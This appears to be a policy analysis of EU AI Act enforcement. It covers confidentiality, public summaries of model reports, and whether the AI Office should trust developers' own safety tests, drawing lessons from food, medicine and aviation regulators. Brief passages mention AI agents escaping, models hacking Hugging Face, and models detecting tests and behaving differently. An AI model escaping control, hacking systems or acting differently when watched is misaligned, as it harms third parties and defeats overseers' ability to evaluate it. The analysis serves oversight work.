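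Under Article 78, officials may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it once it has served its purpose. Deletion reduces the damage a leak could do, but it could leave the Office with nothing to compare a company's next model with. When officials request test results, they should therefore state that later comparison is one of the purposes.

Article 78 protects only confidential information, and a company cannot make an ordinary fact a trade secret by marking it "confidential". The article also preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. If the AI Office found that a model on sale could help someone make a pathogen, Article 78 would not prevent it from warning national authorities.

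Many documents mix real secrets with harmless facts. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 competition case in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked whether disclosing trade secrets was "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". That ruling does not bind the Commission, but the test is useful. To judge Company A's claim about biological risk, outsiders need to know its threshold and how many novices it tested, and neither figure would help a competitor much. Outsiders could judge the claim without knowing the exact laboratory task.

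The Commission and member states can also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. They may not be able to share it with the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced testers of these models, because the article refers to "regulatory authorities". The chairs of the safety chapter pointed out that the institute has no regulation to enforce.

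### Asking the Commission for documents

Under Regulation 1049/2001, anyone living in the EU can request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The regulation has exceptions for public security, commercial interests and decision-making, among others. Officials are supposed to interpret these exceptions narrowly and check each document separately. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* argues that the Commission has weakened this right of access.

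EU courts let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents are confidential, such as the files of a current antitrust investigation. Anyone requesting these documents must then show an overriding public interest in their disclosure without having seen them. In December 2024 the Commission extended the presumption to proceedings under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on large online platforms. Privacy International objects that no court had approved a presumption for either law.

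The group's account does not mention the AI Act, but it describes internal guidance under which the Commission refuses access during some investigations even where the courts have not yet approved a presumption. A request for OpenAI's or Anthropic's answers about their escaped agents would therefore probably fail for now. The Commission would have a good reason to refuse, because the answers could reveal what officials know and suspect. That reason becomes much weaker once a case is closed.

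Even a successful request can take so long that the company might have replaced the model by the time a researcher obtains its Model Report. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, describes a case in which the Commission ruled on 18 documents almost four months late and refused access to protect a company's commercial interests. Another applicant asked in December 2025 for records of how the Code was drafted. Two months later, the Commission proposed limiting the request to 15 documents, although participants had submitted nearly 1,000 relevant feedback forms.

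The volume of requests explains some of the delay. The Commission received 6,938 initial applications in 2024 and 641 requests to review a full or partial refusal, according to a Commission report on EU Monitor. According to the same report, the December 2024 rules list types of documents that the public should be able to access directly. The Office should publish its routine documents on general-purpose models in the same way, which would also save officials from handling requests for them.

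### What the scientific panel must publish

The European Commission's rules for the scientific panel require the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations "without undue delay", with exceptions for confidential business information, trade secrets and the "strategic interests of the Union".

The last exception is the most worrying, because the rules do not define it. The Commission could sensibly use it to withhold an opinion that explains how to attack a power grid, but it might also try to withhold one that embarrasses a European developer or complicates trade talks. The rules also do not specify whether one secret paragraph justifies withholding a whole opinion. Since they start from a general duty of transparency, the secretariat should remove only the sensitive passages and explain each removal.

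The rules list no exceptions to the duty to publish a hearing's conclusions, so panel members will need to write conclusions that contain no secrets. That should be easy for a hearing on test methods, but harder if a witness describes a particular company's safeguards.

### The summaries companies must publish

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code (Future of Life Institute copy), signatories should publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and of any updates. A Model Report summary must describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and any material whose publication would make their safeguards less effective.

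The measure has three weaknesses:

- **Necessity:** a company has to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it makes that judgement first.
- **Timing:** the measure sets no deadline, so a summary could appear months after the model's release.
- **Redactions:** a company does not have to show where it removed something, or why.

A company also does not need a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can skip the Framework summary only if all its models qualify.

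The next version of the Code should make the summary due on the same day as the full Model Report. The company will already have written the full report by then, so the summary would add little work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, states that it is the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the Code. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under a California law on frontier AI.

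The summary sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second biological tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline is fairly demanding, because a company that compared its model with today's chatbots would find a smaller gain. OpenAI says it decides in advance which test scores suggest a model has reached a new tier, but the tier tables do not include those scores.

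The summary has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Since the Code calls for measurable tiers, outsiders can fairly ask whether the full Framework contains any. The Office can check this, but outsiders would not have known to raise the question without the summary.

### What was public by December 2026

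OpenAI's summary covers the company's general method, not the results for a particular model. Its July post on compliance directs readers to system cards and does not mention Model Report summaries, so it is unclear whether the company regards the cards as its summaries. Anthropic lists two similar policies on its Transparency Hub, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Office could help readers by keeping a page of links to the document each signatory considers its official summary.

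The European Commission's page on the scientific panel, last updated on 5 November, has the members' names, biographies and declarations of interest. It does not include any panel opinions, hearing conclusions or rules of procedure. The panel may not have produced any opinions yet, so this does not show that the secretariat has broken its duty to publish. The missing rules of procedure are a more immediate concern, because they could show how the panel votes on an alert.

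Guidance on the Code is easier to find. The European Commission has published its report on the July workshop and its study of Commitment 8, so every company gets the same guidance, including those that cannot afford a lobbyist in Brussels.

Meeting records are much less detailed. Four days after the Advisory Forum met on 16 November, the European Commission published a news article about the meeting. It mentions enforcement, incidents and advances in AI capabilities, but doesn't report what anyone said about them. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents in small groups, which reported their conclusions to the full meeting, but the article leaves those conclusions out.

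Information about incidents can depend on journalists. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Office could make this clearer to companies by publishing anonymous examples of incidents that do and don't qualify.

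The Office's formal questions are confidential too, but companies that receive them can discuss them with their lawyers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports in an article for IAPP members that the August requests included additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office could publish the standard questions without revealing anything about a particular company. Researchers would then know what it asks, and smaller developers could prepare without paying for advice.

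### The case for publication

Outsiders can find mistakes that officials miss. Martino Lena could question OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes because the decision was public. A reader of Company A's test might notice that it covered only novices working alone. The Office has its own specialists, but they have many reports to read and may have the same blind spots.

Publication also makes it riskier to mislead the Office. Most of a company's employees may never see its confidential Model Report, but they can read a public summary. If the summary describes 25 days of testing and an engineer knows there were only five, the engineer can report the discrepancy through the whistleblower channel. Business customers may notice problems too, for example if a safeguard described in the summary does not work in the product they bought.

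### The case for secrecy

Some evidence should be kept confidential. A description of how a tester got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and a detailed biological test might contain instructions that are dangerous even without the model. Test questions also lose their value once companies train models on them. Some evidence includes trade secrets, and a company will be reluctant to explain a new training method if its competitors can read the explanation.

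It is less clear that secrecy makes companies more candid. The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies confidentiality as a way to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities, and does not mention companies' candour. Companies probably speak more freely in private about near misses or plans for their next model. But they must answer a formal request correctly whether or not they expect publicity, because a false answer can lead to a fine. Candour is therefore a much stronger reason to keep voluntary talks private than to hide the results of required tests.

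Some companies may also want secrecy to avoid embarrassment. If Company B admits that its model has crossed a biological threshold, it may alarm customers and show attackers which model to try. But attackers can already try any model on sale, and OpenAI says publicly that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The public has a strong interest in knowing that a dangerous capability exists, even if it should not see the details.

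### Options between secrecy and publication

The simplest improvement would be for a company to state what it removed and whether the removal affects the conclusion. Withheld material can matter a great deal. METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples withheld from the public. For example, a company might run eight biological tests and describe in its summary only the five its model passed. The statement should disclose that the full report contains three more tests and that the model did worse on them. The company should write the statement, but the Office should check it against the full report and publish any correction.

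Publishing methods without results would provide less protection than it appears to. Suppose Company A disclosed its scenario, the number of novices and its 40-point threshold, but not the 20-point gain. Readers could criticise the test but could not tell whether the model was well below the threshold or one point away. Publishing the gain would not help anyone make a pathogen. Companies should usually publish both the method and the main result, and withhold the laboratory task and the exact prompts.

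The Office could offer a secure reading room where approved researchers can read, but not copy, documents that are too sensitive to publish. EU law already allows something similar for a company's outside advisers when the company faces a possible fine. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks, but the AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right. The Office would probably need each company's consent or a change in the law before it could show Model Reports to researchers it had not appointed.

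A reading room would suit a biosecurity specialist who wants to check whether a test was realistic. It would be less useful for rerunning the test, which also requires the model and the data. Researchers should also have the right to publish their conclusions after a short check for secrets. Otherwise, a researcher could find a serious error and be unable to tell anyone except the Office.

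## How far should a regulator rely on evidence from the companies it regulates?

Even if companies published everything they safely could, the AI Office would still have to decide how much of it to believe. It needs company evidence because only the companies have their unreleased models, training records and abandoned tests. Regulators of food, medicines and aircraft have faced the same problem for decades. Their experience suggests that a company's own tests can be good evidence if the regulator knows about all of them and can check some for itself.

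### The case for relying on companies

Developers have the models, the engineers and the computing power. A team that has worked with a model for months knows how to get it to perform at its best, while newcomers might spend their first week getting the tools to work. Public testers could therefore spend a lot of money and still get a less accurate result than the developer would.

Repeating tests also takes time. An extra month of public testing before every release would delay bad models, but also good ones, such as those that help companies fix security holes. Repeating tests would also give more people access to dangerous material and unreleased models.

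The most persuasive argument for relying on developers' evidence is that a developer creates the risk and profits from the product, so it should pay to show that the risk is acceptable. If the regulator did the testing, taxpayers would pay instead, and the developer might test less because it expected officials to catch any danger. After an accident, the developer could point out that the government had tested the model too.

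Companies also have reasons to be honest. A false answer to a formal request can lead to a fine, and a dangerous product can lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

### The case for independent evidence

Developers gain from good results, which can distort their research even when nobody lies. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, a research network. They found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results, and the usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Some of the difference may not be bias, since companies prefer to test products they expect to work.

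Developers also choose what to measure. Company A studied novices honestly and competently, but its study could not show what a small trained group might do with the same model.

A subtler risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This can happen without bribes or job offers, because officials who read only company reports will learn from them what a normal test looks like. If every report describes a month of testing, a month will seem thorough, whether or not it is long enough to find a model's dangers.

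Reading more reports does not solve this problem. Developers hire from the same small group of specialists and use similar methods, so ten reassuring reports may all contain the same mistake.

Relying on companies for evidence also lets them decide when the regulator hears about a problem. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly notified the EU of the breach as well, so the complaint may be a little unfair, but the news came from the company either way.

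The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The burden of proof determines who must produce and pay for the evidence, but someone else can still check it.

### A hypothetical example with numbers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe. Safe models pass a safety test 95% of the time, whoever runs it. Unsafe models pass the developer's test 60% of the time but an independent test only 20% of the time, because independent testers look harder for safety problems.

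| | Developer's test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 95% of 900 = 855 | 95% of 900 = 855 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 60% of 100 = 60 | 20% of 100 = 20 |
| All models that pass | 915 | 875 |
| Chance that a model that passed is unsafe | 60 ÷ 915 ≈ 6.6% | 20 ÷ 875 ≈ 2.3% |

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. For the developer's test, it gives (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.066.

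Before any test, the chance that a model is unsafe is 10%. A pass on the developer's test lowers that chance by about a third, and a pass on an independent test lowers it by more than three-quarters. The developer's test is therefore useful evidence, even though it misses most unsafe models.

The example leaves out several things that would matter in practice:

- **The true share of unsafe models.** Nobody knows it, and it may rise as models become more capable. If half of all models were unsafe, the figures after a pass would be 39% and 17%.
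- **Repeated attempts.** Suppose a developer runs its test three times and reports only the best result. If the runs are independent of each other, an unsafe model now passes 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³), and almost every safe model passes. The chance that a model that passed is unsafe is then 9.4%, so the test has told the regulator almost nothing.
- **Poor independent tests.** Outsiders with two days and only the public product might pass 70% of unsafe models. Their pass would leave a 7.6% chance of danger, which is worse than the developer's result.
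- **Shared mistakes.** If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, a model that passes both has about a 1.5% chance of being unsafe. If the developer's test catches only models that the independent test would catch anyway, the figure stays at about 2.3%.
- **The size of the harm.** A 2.3% risk might be tolerable if "unsafe" means that a model sometimes gives bad tax advice. It is far too high if the model could help someone start an epidemic.

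The problem of repeated attempts is the easiest to fix, and food and medicines regulators have already tried to fix it.

### Food safety: registering company studies

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide or food additive in the EU pays for the safety studies. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses them, and the Commission and member states decide what to allow. EU food law therefore separates risk assessment from risk management. There is no such separation at the AI Office, which assesses models on behalf of the same Commission that decides whether to act.

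The public lost confidence in this system during a dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate probably carcinogenic, while EFSA concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer. EFSA had relied partly on company studies that the public could not read. More than a million people signed a European Citizens' Initiative, and the EU responded with a reform intended to make the studies more reliable, objective and independent, as *New legislation on transparency and sustainability of the EU risk assessment model* (2019) explains.

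Since March 2021, companies have had to tell EFSA about each study they commission to support an application, and the laboratories have had to do the same. EFSA does not treat an application as valid if the company relies on a study it never registered or leaves out a registered study without a good reason. Either mistake can delay the application by at least six months.

EFSA publishes the studies, except where a company can justify confidentiality, and asks the public whether other relevant data exist, according to Food Safety News' *EU rules on risk assessment come into force* (2021). The Commission also planned to visit laboratories over four years to check whether they followed the relevant standards. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, it can ask EFSA to commission a publicly funded study to verify the evidence.

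In 2023 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén examined 35 studies of pesticides' effects on the developing brain that companies had sent to American regulators. They found that the companies had not disclosed nine of the studies to the EU. Under the current rules, a study that a company commissioned for an EU application would appear in EFSA's register, but one commissioned only for the American market might still be missing.

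It is harder to show that the reform has made EFSA's conclusions more accurate. A pesticide approval can last up to 15 years, so the new rules reach older products slowly. Registering a study doesn't show whether the laboratory did the work properly. EFSA has therefore developed a checklist for verifying that safety studies followed a set of quality rules called good laboratory practice, and tested it on many studies. When its assessors found a problem, they also considered whether the study was still scientifically reliable.

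The Office could copy the register more easily than the rest of the system. Food laboratories mostly follow standard protocols, while AI developers often invent their own. A toxicity study on rats can last two years, but an AI team may run hundreds of small tests in a week. Registering every small test would be pointless, so an AI register should cover only the tests a company will use to justify a release.

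### Medicines: company trials that the regulator can inspect

Drug companies also test their own products. They usually have to register the trials and write down in advance what they will measure, and officials can inspect the hospitals involved. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also reanalyses the raw data on individual patients.

A 2008 study by Erick Turner and colleagues shows how much a regulator's access to unpublished evidence can matter. It examined 74 FDA-registered trials of 12 antidepressants. Of the trials published in medical journals, 94% appeared to have positive results, but the FDA's reviews found positive results in only 51% of all 74. The agency was working with company trials, but it knew about the unpublished ones and what each trial was originally designed to measure.

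Registration may also change the results that researchers report. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials from before 2000, when registration became standard, found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 trials afterwards. The drop is large enough to take seriously, although other things changed over the same period and researchers may already have found the most effective treatments.

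These results support relying on company evidence, as long as the company cannot hide its failures. The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. A drug stays the same throughout a trial and after approval, while a developer can change a model or give it new tools every week. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. Drug companies have to wait for approval, whereas an AI company can release its model without the Office's opinion.

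### Aircraft: when company staff act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify parts of a design on its behalf. In March 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. While the FAA was delegating this work, no passenger of a large US airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018.

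Boeing's 737 MAX showed how the system could fail. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. It later extended the software to low-speed flight, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

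The employees who certified designs for the FAA also worked for Boeing, so their loyalties could conflict. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a congressional committee later obtained, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf.

The AI Act gives no developer's employee this kind of authority, but in practice the Office may depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. The FAA had its own engineers, detailed design standards and a long record of accident investigations, and it still missed the problem. The Office has fewer specialists and newer standards. It also doesn't approve models before release, so there is no set point when a company must answer all its questions.

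### The UK's access by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute has no power to demand access to a model, but companies have often let it test their models before release. The companies get free work from skilled testers and can tell customers that a government body has examined the product. The institute's work has been useful. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

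The weakness is that a company can refuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The institute also has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, since it needs their next models. The AI Office can use its formal powers if a company stops cooperating, so it should find it easier to report unfavourable findings.

Public testers may also face pressure from their own governments. In November 2026, the American government's AI safety centre had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. Critics feared that its findings on risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons could be softened to suit the technology industry, according to Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026). The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also wants Europe to have a strong AI industry, so the EU should not assume that it is free from such pressure.

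| Regime | Who runs most of the tests | Must the product wait for approval? | How the regulator can learn of unwelcome results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU food safety | Laboratories the company pays | Yes, for pesticides, additives and other regulated products | Register of studies |
| Medicines | Companies and the hospitals they pay | Yes | Trial registers, inspections and, in the US, raw data |
| US aircraft | Manufacturers | Yes | The FAA's own engineers and the manufacturer's duty to disclose |
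| UK AI Security Institute | Developers, with some tests by the institute | No | Its own tests, where a company agrees |
| EU AI Act | Developers | No | Model Reports, formal requests, its own evaluations and whistleblowers |

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The Office has more than 140 staff, but only a minority work on the safety of advanced models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes a parliamentary reply in which Henna Virkkunen put the AI Safety unit at more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds are well suited to judging a hacking incident, but it is less clear how many of the staff could judge a biological uplift study.

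Other counts are similar. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number of staff at 36 in late July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report from September that put it at about 40 and found that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement. All these counts are well below the 100 that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had asked for.

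The unit shares the work with a unit for regulation and compliance, and together they have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available across the two units during 2027. Fortune (2026) reports 38 additional people, probably referring to the same recruitment, and some of them may have other duties. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an earlier plan for 53 extra staff to handle centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI under supervision.

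Christoph reports that the non-profit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. To reach 160, they would need about 49 more in the next three years, even on the generous assumption that everyone in both units works on general-purpose models.

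A rough calculation suggests that 160 is a reasonable target. Suppose the Office wanted to test all of the roughly 33 models that exceeded the systemic-risk threshold in July 2025. If four testers spent 20 business days on each of the Code's four dangers for every model, the work would take 10,560 working days, or 48 people working full time for a year. The whole safety unit could not do this even if it stopped all other work, including reading Model Reports and answering whistleblowers. The number of models is also likely to grow.

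AI Founders predicts that such a small team will act mainly on complaints rather than check companies systematically, which seems likely for now. Relying on complaints would be a poor way to find a danger that no customer or employee has noticed.

### Money and scientific leadership

The Office also started with less money than its British counterpart. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives figures of €46.5 million for the Office and £100 million for the UK institute at its start. The figures are old, and the Office does more than test models, so they show the difference in ambition better than they show what the Office can afford today. Even so, a company facing a fine of several billion euros could find it worth spending €46.5 million on lawyers and experts.

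Money may not be the main obstacle to hiring. The British government freed its institute from much of the usual bureaucracy, so it could recruit more like a start-up. Transformer found that at least two members of the AI Office had moved to the institute within a year. The Commission should be able to offer specialists faster recruitment and better pay without waiting for a larger budget. The Office has also sought outside technical assistance, but it needs enough experts of its own to tell whether a contractor has done good work.

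Scientific leadership was another early weakness. More than 100 days after the Office was set up, it had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The Centre for Future Generations criticised this in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. As enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate as adviser. Abate is a computer scientist at Oxford who works on ways to verify how systems behave. His role covers model testing and evaluation as well as innovation and adoption. One person can do both, but it would be a mistake to let innovation and adoption take time from testing while the Office is still deciding how to test models.

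The Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that a regulator can make progress before it fines anyone. Officials opened proceedings against X within months, and platforms began to take the law more seriously, although no early case led to a fine in the first year. But Christoph notes that the team enforcing that law had more staff than the AI Office and could draw on years of competition cases. The AI Office will probably have to choose its cases more carefully.

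Sharing work with other governments would help. The EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing common ways to evaluate models. Members could share test methods even when confidentiality rules prevent them from sharing a company's results.

### Registering tests before they run

The Office should start with registration, which is the easiest improvement to make. Before running a test that it will use to justify a release, a company would tell the Office which model version it was testing, what danger it was looking for, how many attempts it would make and what score would count as crossing the threshold. It would then have to report the result, whatever it was. The Office could keep the entry confidential until the model's release.

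In the hypothetical example, this would prevent a developer from running a test three times and reporting the best result. The chance that a model that passed is unsafe would fall from 9.4% to 6.6%, and officials would not have to run any extra tests.

A company could still run a test in private first and register it only once it knew the model would pass. The food rules make this harder by requiring the laboratory to notify EFSA as well. The Office could similarly ask outside evaluators to confirm each registered test and, if it became suspicious, compare the register with the company's computing logs.

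Engineers must also remain free to explore. Some of the most worrying findings come from someone trying an odd prompt, which no one could have registered in advance. Companies should report such findings as unregistered, and the Office should never ignore a danger because the test that revealed it was not registered.

Registration can add paperwork, as the food rules show, and some companies will object to that. EFSA (2021) needed more than 30 questions and answers to explain its new procedures. An AI register should be much simpler, perhaps a one-page form.

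### Spot checks

A spot check is a surprise test of a few models. Testing seven of the 33 models, about one in five, for a single danger each would take 560 working days a year if each test took four people 20 business days. That is the work of two to three full-time staff, which the present safety unit could manage.

The checks would catch few dangerous models directly. In the hypothetical, 915 models pass the developer's test, and 60 of these are unsafe. If the Office retested one in five, it would test 183 models, 12 of them unsafe. It would catch about ten of those if the two tests made unrelated mistakes, leaving about 50 unsafe models on the market.

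Most of the benefit would come from deterrence. A developer that might face a surprise test has a reason to look harder for problems itself. If its own test then passed 40% of unsafe models instead of 60%, the chance that a passing model is unsafe would fall from 6.6% to 4.5%, even for models the Office never tested.

The Office should test some models chosen at random and others because of a tip or a strange result. If it tested only suspicious models, a company with a polished report could expect to avoid testing. It should sometimes rerun the company's test, which would reveal a false or careless result, and sometimes use a different test, which could reveal a weakness in the company's method.

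A company chosen for a random check might argue that neither ground for an evaluation under Article 92 applies to it. The Office could answer that every model in the pool presents systemic risk by law, but it would be safer to have signatories agree to random checks in the next version of the Code.

### Evaluators paid through a common fund

Another industry provides unusually good evidence for a common fund that pays evaluators and assigns them to developers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment, published in 2013. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements.

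These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment introduced the fund and the repeated measurements together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, which is a reason to adopt both. AI evaluation would be harder to reform than pollution audits. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get a fairly definite answer, while two good evaluators may disagree about what a model can do. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, but few people are qualified to test the most advanced models. At first, the fund might have only two or three evaluators to choose from for each danger.

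The cost should not be a serious obstacle. If testing a model for one danger cost €500,000, testing 20 new models a year for all four dangers would cost €40 million. Ten developers could cover this by paying an average of €4 million each, which is modest for companies that can afford to train such models. Each company's contribution should depend on its size and number of models, and never on the test results.

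A fund would not guarantee evaluators access to models, so its rules should entitle them to the same model versions and working time that the Code promises. Evaluators should report any refusal to the Office.

### Matching trust to the claim

The Office can trust a company's claims more when they are easy to check or go against the company's interest than when they are hard to check and very convenient for the company.

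| What the company claims | How far to rely on its word | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Which versions exist and how long testing lasted | Quite far, because records can expose a false answer | Formal request for the records |
| The model has crossed a danger threshold | Very far, because the admission is costly | Questions about the new safeguards |
| The model got a particular test score | Fairly far, if the company registered the test | Rerun a few tests |
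| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Not very far | Independent test of a version without safeguards |
| The safeguards withstand attack | Not very far | Independent attempts to get round them |
| No other incidents have occurred | Only provisionally | Records from victims, and whistleblowers |

A company can occasionally benefit from admitting that its model is dangerous, since the danger also makes the model seem impressive and may attract customers or investors. But if the Office wrongly believes such an admission, the usual result is some unnecessary caution, whereas people may get hurt if it wrongly believes that a model is harmless. The Office should therefore use its few testers mainly to check companies' claims that their models are safe.
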